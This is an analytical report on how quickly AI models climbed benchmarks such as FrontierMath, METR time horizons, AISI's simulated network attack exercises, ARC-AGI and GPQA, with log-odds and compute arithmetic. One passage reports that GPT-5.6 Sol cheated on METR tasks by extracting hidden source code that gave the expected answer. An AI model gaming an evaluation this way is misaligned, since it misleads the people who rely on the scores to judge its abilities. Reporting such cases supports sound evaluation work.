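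Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, which means it solved about 250 problems, so no model had solved at least 80 of those by the previous October. But Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in the meantime, and those could account for all 80.

Most of the gain on Tier 4, which has the hardest problems, was new ability, while the gain on the easier tiers could have been mostly reliability. Epoch AI counted nine Tier 4 problems that any model had solved by October 2025. GPT-5 Pro solved six per run at the time, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March 2026. At most three of the 12 extra problems could have been among those already solved by October, so at least nine were new. Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems in January, which could explain two of the new ones.

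### The step model

Epoch AI also gives a simple model of why a problem can look impossible and still be within reach. Suppose that a problem takes k steps, and that the model gets each one right with probability p. Then:

probability of solving the problem = p^k

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% |

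A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in 1,024 attempts, and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Epoch AI would still call such a problem within reach. But if all ten retried problems had been like this, 1,000 attempts in total would have produced no solution 38% of the time, so the experiment could not show whether the chance of success was very small or zero.

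The model also helps explain why scores on long tasks can rise suddenly. Raising the success rate per step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 90%, and on a 32-step task from 3% to 72%. Someone who saw only the scores on the 32-step task would see an AI system go from failing almost always to succeeding most of the time.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently, that every step is equally hard and that one failure ruins the attempt. But a model that misreads a question will probably misread it every time, so repeating the attempt helps less than the formula predicts. A model that checks its work can notice a mistake in step 4 and fix it in step 7, so it does better than the formula predicts.

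### One-hour tasks at 50% and at 80%

METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task can be before AI models start to fail at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and attributed the growth in task length mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity by how long they take skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A one-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, and AI agents are typically several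 times faster on the tasks they complete.

The curve is a straight line on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a success rate s, a task length t and a 50% horizon h:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = β × log₂(h / t)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average of about 0.6 for β, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. Getting there from even odds takes ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task's length, so the 80% horizon should be about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. If longer tasks simply had more steps, and each step failed independently, it would be only 3.1 times shorter.

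Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4 |
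| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 6 |

The first model in the list with an 80% horizon of at least an hour is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its interval runs from about half an hour to more than two hours, so its true horizon may be shorter than an hour. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, is the first whose whole interval is above an hour.

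Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% success on tasks of about an hour in February 2025. Its 50% horizon was about 50 minutes on METR's original tasks and about an hour on the larger set METR adopted in January 2026. Models therefore took about ten months to go from 50% to 80% on one-hour tasks, or 14 if Mythos Preview is the first clear case of 80%. The gap is eight months instead of ten if counted from o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and whose 50% horizon Kwa and colleagues put at around 110 minutes.

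The change of task suite made little difference to METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was around 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, and 4.9 hours on the new one. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

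The fitted curve also predicts a lag of ten months. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days for the 50% horizon, and 2.3 doublings take about 300 days. If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, a model ten months from now will complete 80% of the time the tasks that a model completes half the time today. A contributor to *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion, questioned this because the two horizons had recently diverged after a long period of growing at similar rates. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that this difference may be noise, and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was back to about six for Mythos Preview.

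Unreliability explains only part of the lag. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Perfect reliability on the mixed tasks would have raised its overall success rate to only about 67%. To reach 80%, a model also has to solve two in five of the tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

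Cheating has since made the horizons hard to measure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

### A 32-step exercise in a simulated network

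The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the usual test as ten runs with a limit of 100 million tokens each. Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 all failed to finish, and their best single run completed 22 steps.

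| Reported | Model | Full runs | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Best closed model | 7 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the next two from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's earlier *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs. The July figures come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had finished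 the exercise by then.

The rise from three full runs to six was between two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that one was an early internal version and the other was a much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected partners. With ten runs each, the 30-point difference has a standard error of about 21 points, so it could be due to chance. The change from no full runs among seven earlier models to several successful ones is much less likely to be due to chance.

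Under the step model, a rise from three complete runs in ten to seven implies that the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.1%. But the 32 steps are clearly not equally hard. If they were, a model that averages 16 steps, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would finish about 22% of its runs and would fail all ten only 9% of the time. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A model that gets past one or two difficult steps may therefore gain a lot at once.

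Some runs may also have failed because they ran out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so it would probably have succeeded more often with a higher limit.

AISI has since built a harder exercise, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route through the network. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

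A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, which made the exercise easier. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit such work in the public versions. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out within a few months of each other, and one failed every time while the other succeeded every time.

### Comparing the three lags

| Measure | First successes | More reliable success | Lag |
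|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | October 2025: GPT-5 solves 46% at least once in 32 runs | March 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro solves 50% in one run | At most 5 months |
| METR's one-hour tasks | February 2025: 50% | December 2025 to April 2026: 80% | 10 to 14 months |
| The Last Ones | April 2026: 3 of 10 | By July 2026: 7 of 10 | At most 3 months |

On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 80% on METR's tasks is a rise of 1.4, and going from 30% to 70% on The Last Ones is a rise of 1.7. Models made the larger rise in less than a third of the time.

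Part of the reason is that The Last Ones is a single task, so once one model has completed it, later models need only complete it more often. METR's lag covers many tasks, including some that the earlier models never solved, so it also includes the time models took to gain new abilities. AISI's shorter cyber tasks are also a collection and show a similar pace. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and AISI measured 73% for Mythos Preview a year later. The difference may also reflect faster progress in 2026, and the result for The Last Ones rests on only ten runs per model.

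The lag on FrontierMath depends on how many attempts are allowed for the first success. GPT-5 needed four runs to solve 39% of the problems, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to that in one run a month later. All models together had solved 57%, which no single model had matched by March 2026, and a correction to the benchmark in June makes the exact catch-up date unclear. The lag on MATH was much longer. In June 2022, a mid-sized Minerva model solved 84.5% of the problems in at least one of 256 attempts, and o1-preview was the first to match that with one answer per problem, 27 months later.

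Even the later figures in the table are far from showing that a model succeeds every time. The strongest result is 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that about 5% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the fitted curve held up to a 99% success rate, with β at 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or roughly five minutes for Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is about 17 hours.

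## How many months and model generations the climbs took

Scores took 16 months from launch to get near the maximum on ARC-AGI-2, 24 on GPQA, 42 on MATH and up to 75 on ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, so MATH and ARC-AGI-1 were slow and the other two were typical.

The table below gives the landmarks for every version of the five benchmarks. The generations column always counts OpenAI's flagship models, even when another company set the record, so that the rows can be compared. In order, these models are GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The first figure in the column is the number of generations from the benchmark's launch to halfway, and the second is the number from launch to near the ceiling.

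| Test | Launch | Months to halfway | Months to near ceiling | OpenAI generations | Record-setting models | Break in the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | 15 with voting, 29 with one answer | 42 | 0 and 3 | At least 3 | 500-problem subset from 2023 |
| GPQA Diamond, corrected for guessing | November 2023 | 10 | 24 | 2 and 5 | 9 | None |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 61 | At most 75 | 4 and 7, from GPT-3 | At least 4 | Contest entries and commercial models had different hidden tasks |
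| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 9 | 16 | 3 and 6, from o3 | At least 3 | Outside software set two of the records |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 6 | Not reached | 3 | 4 | New prompt after launch |
| SWE-bench, full set | October 2023 | Not reached after 18 | Not reached after 18 | – | At least 3 | Agents replaced single patches |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | At most 11 | 80.9% after 18 | At most 2 | – | Developers left out different tasks |
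| SWE-Bench Pro | Late 2025 | Under 8 | 80.3% after 8, above the likely ceiling | – | – | Different harnesses |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | November 2024 | 16 | Not reached | 5, from o1 | At least 4 | Higher token limit from November 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, corrected | June 2026 | Passed at release | 87% at release | – | 1 | 128 problems corrected or removed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | July 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | – | 4 | Higher token limit from November 2025 |
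| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | June 2026 | Passed at release | 3 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 19 problems corrected or removed |

Recent climbs took fewer months but not fewer generations. OpenAI replaced its flagship three times while MATH scores climbed, about once every 14 months, and six times while ARC-AGI-2 scores climbed, or once every three months. A generation was a smaller step in 2026 than in 2022, so the number of generations a climb took is hard to interpret without the dates.

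### Log-odds and the S-shaped curve

Months alone are a poor basis for comparison because the climbs started and stopped at different scores. Counting the percentage points gained doesn't solve this, since a point represents a bigger change near the ends of the scale than in the middle. For example, a nine-point gain from 50% to 59% reduces a model's failures by about a fifth, while one from 90% to 99% reduces them by nine-tenths.

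Log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, put these gains on a more even scale. A score of 5% is −2.9, 50% is 0, and 90% is 2.2. If a model's capability rises steadily and its score is a logistic function of that capability, the log-odds rise in a straight line. The score itself follows an S-shape, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

A rise from 5% to 90% is 5.1 units of log-odds, 2.9 of which come before 50%. If log-odds rise at a steady rate, scores that took a year to rise from 5% to 50% should reach 90% about nine months later.

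Google's Pro models on GPQA fit this pattern remarkably well. The scores are Epoch AI's, corrected for guessing:

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 12% | – | −2.0 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28% | 16 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 55% | 27 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 24 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 12 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

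Measured in points, Google's progress seems to speed up and then slow by half. In log-odds, each generation added about the same amount.

The log-odds of MATH scores rose at a nearly constant rate only if the harness is allowed to change. With one answer per problem, they were −2.6 in March 2021, −0.7 in June 2022 and 2.9 in September 2024. Adding the 73.5% that GPT-4 scored in August 2023 with code and self-checking gives rates of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.7 units a year over the three intervals. Using the 50.4% it scored in words alone instead gives 1.5, 0.6 and 2.7.

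ARC-AGI-1 doesn't fit at all. Language models scored at or near 0% for more than four years, and a score of exactly 0% has no log-odds. The log-odds then rose by 4.1 in seven months, as the score went from GPT-4o's 5% to the o3 preview's 75.7%.

### Units per year

The rates below are this report's own arithmetic from the published scores.

| Test | First score | Last score | Rise in log-odds | Months | Units per year |
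|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | 98% | 5.3 | 75 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 80.9% | 2.1 | 18 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 94.8% | 5.5 | 42 | 1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, corrected for guessing | 19% | 91% | 3.7 | 24 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench, full set | 1.96% | 33.8% | 3.2 | 18 | 2.2 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, original | Under 2% | 50% | At least 3.9 | 16 | At least 2.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | 6% | 38% | 2.2 | 8 | 3.3 |
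| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 2.6 | 8 | 3.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 4% | 92.5% | 5.7 | 16 | 4.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 88% | 97.6% | 1.7 | 3 | 6.9 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% | 62.7% | 5.8 | 6 | 11.6 |

The record has only one score for the corrected Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, so a rate can't be calculated. The ARC-AGI-1 climb starts from the 2020 contest winner's score because the language models of the time scored 0%.

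Some of these rates would change a lot if a model had solved one problem more or fewer. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 corrected Tier 4 problems. If it had solved 39, the rate would be 4.0 units a year instead of 6.9, and if it had solved all 41, the rate would be infinite.

The highest achievable score affects the rate almost as much. If 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty and no model can pass them fairly, the rise from 33.2% to 80.9% becomes 40% to 97% of what is achievable, and the rate increases from 1.4 to 2.5 units a year.

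ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem because its score rewards efficiency and is not the share of tasks completed. If a model that already finishes every level cuts its actions from five times to twice the human number, its score rises from 4% to 25%, or 2.1 units. Its rate of 11.6 units a year therefore can't be compared with the other rates, although ARC-AGI-3 clearly went from nearly impossible to partly solved very quickly.

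### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have the same problem when people sit different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of results. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab applies the theory to AI models. Each question can have a difficulty, a discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones) and a chance of being guessed correctly.

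The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version of this idea with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of the score are α(C − D), so a steady rise in capability makes them rise in a straight line whose steepness depends on the benchmark.

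The effect of the slope is easiest to see with numbers. The capabilities below are estimates by Ho and colleagues, and the two benchmarks are invented, both with a difficulty of 2.0:

| Model | Capability | Score at slope 5 | Score at slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 24% | 9% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 80% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 96% | 99.8% |

The same four models' scores rise gradually on one benchmark and suddenly on the other. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are all about equally hard, and a shallow one when they range from easy to very hard. According to Epoch AI, steep benchmarks probably saturate quickly, and shallow ones can be used to distinguish between models for longer.

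Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,800 possible scores. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI now includes 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

Before fitting its index, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and known errors. It divides the old FrontierMath scores by the share of sound problems, which assumes that no model could pass a faulty one. Models very likely passed some, so the index gives them too much credit for the old scores, except where newer ones have replaced them.

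An overall score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 on software. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress.

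### The objection that the S-shape is an assumption

Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve in advance, so the index can't prove that capability rises in a straight line. They say that they wanted the simplest curve that stays between 0% and 100%, and that scores generally follow an S-shape over time. Many other curves are S-shaped, and using one of them would leave the ranking of models much the same but change the distances between them. Claims about the speed of progress depend on those distances.

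The step model of long tasks gives a plausible alternative. Suppose that each task takes many steps and that the failure rate per step falls by the same factor every month. The score is then about e^(−f), where f is the average number of failed steps per task. The value of f is 3.0 at a score of 5%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.105 at 90%, so the failure rate has to fall 4.3-fold to raise the score from 5% to 50% and another 6.6-fold to raise it to 90%.

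On this curve, 44% of the climbing time comes before the score reaches 50%, compared with 57% on the logistic curve. The observed share was 56% on ARC-AGI-2. On MATH, it was 36% with voting and 69% with single answers. These records are too coarse to show which curve fits better.

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the task lengths that METR measured, and found that capability predicted the logarithm of task length well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This supports their ranking of the models, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gaps between them, because METR also assumes a logistic curve when it calculates task lengths.

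The GPQA results are better evidence for the S-shape, since each of the four Google generations added about one unit without any fitting. But they cover only one company's models on one benchmark.

### Did AI progress speed up after 2024?

Faster progress is the most obvious explanation for the shorter recent climbs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for it on four measures: the index, METR's task lengths, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted scores over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

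Progress clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit for each was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The three measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The index includes METR's task lengths as one of its 59 benchmarks, and both it and the mathematics index include MATH's level 5 problems and FrontierMath. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to detect. It also gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for those conditions. Developers can train most easily on tasks with answers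 that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Scores on MATH rose 1.6 units a year, mostly before reasoning models appeared, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose 4.3 units a year, entirely after they appeared. A two- to threefold speed-up would roughly explain this 2.7-fold difference.

The two tests are very different, though, and a comparison within one test supports this explanation less. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA, the best corrected score rose from 23% to 39% between November 2023 and June 2024, a rate of 1.3 units a year. From o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it rose from 69% to 91%, or 1.6 units a year, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. Both rates are rough because the test has 198 questions, so a true doubling is possible, but most of the extra progress on GPQA came in the jump from 39%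 to 69% between the two periods.

### One jump on several tests

OpenAI's first reasoning models raised scores on four of the five benchmarks within a few months. The table compares GPT-4o with an early reasoning model on each test:

| Test | GPT-4o | Early reasoning model | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3% | o1, 94.8% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, corrected for guessing | 32% | o1, 69% | 1.6 |
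| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | o3 as released, medium compute, 53% | 3.1 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% | o3-mini, 11% | At least 1.8 |

On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 was 0.31 units above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released two months earlier. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on average, so that gap equaled about seven months of progress.

The climbs are therefore not independent evidence. One change in how developers trained models accounts for a large part of the rise on MATH, GPQA, ARC-AGI-1 and the early part of FrontierMath. The time to halfway on these tests also depended on when they happened to come out. GPQA came out ten months before o1 and ARC-AGI-1 came out five years before it, and scores on each test took that long to reach halfway.

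Something similar probably happened in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues found that record scores on language benchmarks rose only modestly until 2018, and that several of the largest relative gains came in those two years. They suggest this may be because language models improved abruptly while many of the tests still had room for higher scores.

The jump can't explain the climbs on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath's Tier 4, because all three tests came out after it and their scores started with reasoning models.

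### Tests built just out of reach

Test makers may also have begun to publish benchmarks that current models were closer to solving than it seemed. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it could already learn from the o3 preview's results on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet had no comparable model to learn from when he released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and language models took years to do well on it.

A low starting score doesn't show whether a test is slightly too hard for a model or far too hard. Ho and colleagues point out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. They also warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. A new benchmark can therefore look further out of reach than it is, which makes a fast climb surprising.

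A steeper slope shortens a climb just as faster progress does. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the climb from 5% to 90% takes 22 months on a benchmark with a slope of 5 and 11 months on one with a slope of 10. Doubling the speed of progress on the first benchmark would also cut its climb to 11 months. One curve isn't enough to tell whether a climb was short because the benchmark was steep or because progress was fast.

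The rates in the table are consistent with an effect of steepness. MATH mixes easy and hard problems, and its scores rose by 1.6 units a year. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains only very hard problems, and its scores rose by 3.3 units a year, even on the faulty original version. But Tier 4 is also four years newer, so faster AI progress in recent years could also explain why its scores rose faster.

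Faster progress since 2024 is the best-supported explanation, and it is large enough to account for most of the difference in climb time between MATH and ARC-AGI-2. The jump in performance that came with reasoning models explains why scores on several older tests neared the maximum at about the same time. Designing tests to be just beyond the ability of current models probably accounts for part of the rest, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect.

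### The benchmarks nobody can plot

These five benchmarks are a biased sample, because people write about hard tests that models went on to solve. A test on which every model scored 2% for three years would have looked the same at launch, but it would not be in the table.

The bias is hard to measure because most benchmarks have few recorded results. Of the 3,765 language and vision benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected, only 1,935 had results from at least three different dates. They plotted curves of record scores only for benchmarks with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 654, or 17% of the total. The rest probably include some benchmarks that were too hard, some that were too easy, and some that were unpopular.

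Akhtar and colleagues studied a smaller and more recent group of benchmarks. They read 61 reports from major AI developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. From these and from widely cited papers, they selected 60 text-based tests. A benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. This rule favours tests on which developers like to publish their results, and they have little reason to publish very low scores.

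By the researchers' index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the highest band. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a small difference that was not statistically significant. How often other papers cited a benchmark made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for age.

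The finding about size results partly from how the index is calculated. The index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected noise, which is smaller for larger tests. If those two scores are 80% and 76%, the index is 0.95 for a test with 100 tasks and 0.63 for one with 10,000, so the larger test counts as less saturated even though the scores are identical.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests saturated about as often as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that keeping a test private makes no difference. If private tests saturated only about a quarter of the time, half the public rate, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of the four were saturated.

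The most serious weakness is that the index also counts tightly clustered low scores. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of unsolved mathematics problems, is an extreme case. Epoch AI tested five models on its 68 problems, and the scores were 3%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Applying the formula with its default setting gives:

- noise in the gap: √(0.029 × 0.971 / √68) = 0.059
- gap divided by noise: 0.029 / 0.059 = 0.5
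- index: e^(−0.5²) = 0.78

That falls in the "high saturation" band, although the best model failed 66 of the 68 problems. This is stagnation by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, so their 29 tests may include some that no model has come close to solving.

The study can also err in the other direction. It lists ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure, but by February 2026, three months after the last of the developers' reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

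### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has about 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of academic subjects. CAIS and Scale AI released it in January 2025, when the best model scored about 8%. The best scores have since risen to between 60% and 70%, still far from 90%.

That is a rise of about three units of log-odds in less than two years, or at least 1.5 units a year. Scores on MATH rose at a similar rate, and scores on ARC-AGI-2, which came out two months after HLE, rose nearly three times as fast. HLE covers a very wide range of subjects, many of which require specialist knowledge, so it probably has a shallow slope. HLE opened with a similarly low score in the same period as the benchmarks that climbed fast, which is a reason not to generalise from them.

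HLE may fall out of use before any model scores 90% on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among the company's legacy tests, alongside MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and the company's index uses HLE-Diamond instead. Judging by its name, HLE-Diamond is probably a vetted subset of HLE, as GPQA Diamond is of GPQA. If so, scores on the two tests will belong on separate curves, because a jump between them could come from the removal of faulty questions, as it did on FrontierMath.

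### FrontierMath Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

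Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the benchmark's 68 problems (3%) and that four other models solved none. The standard error on the 3% is about two percentage points. At about the same time, Astra solved all but one of the private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4.

On Tier 4 a model can submit a number without proving it, while on FrontierMath Erdős it has to write a complete formal proof. Writing that proof can take much more work than finding the idea. Epoch AI cites an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem whose ordinary proof was 18 pages long and whose Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Some of the 66 failures may therefore be problems that Astra could have solved on paper.

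Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets, which don't count towards its score. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It solved the two problems from its official run every time, in six attempts at one and four at the other. On the other three, it succeeded in four of ten attempts. It solved none of the remaining problems in 172 attempts, with most problems getting two to five each. The 3% score will therefore rise quickly only if later models can solve problems that Astra never solved.

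By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark. This 25% includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a model's score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The models behind such results may have run on budgets far above $300 per problem. Still, a quarter of the problems that Bloom had picked for their difficulty were solved within about three months.

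Later scores will be harder to interpret because newer models' training data might include some of the 17 published proofs. No model that Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned a solution. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended, which would already leave just 51, each worth about two percentage points.

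The highest achievable score on FrontierMath Erdős is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the remaining problems have a proof short enough for any model or mathematician to find. Somebody had already solved every task in MATH, SWE-bench and the original FrontierMath, even if the answer key was sometimes wrong. Scores on FrontierMath Erdős could level off at 40%, for example, either because models had stopped improving or because no model or mathematician can solve the remaining problems.

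## How much compute the climbs took

Some climbs may have been short because developers used more compute on them. Developers pay for training once, and users pay for inference every time a model answers. Most companies keep training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it in floating-point operations (FLOP), often only to the nearest factor of ten. Inference compute is easier to estimate because companies publish prices, though prices also include profit and hardware costs.

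### Training compute on MATH and GPQA

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A GPT-5 on this trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, a million times as much as GPT-2, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Dividing by 100 for each earlier model gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²¹ for GPT-2. Each figure could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

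Google's Minerva needs a separate calculation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Google trained PaLM, the model underneath Minerva, on 780 billion tokens. With 540 billion parameters, that comes to:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

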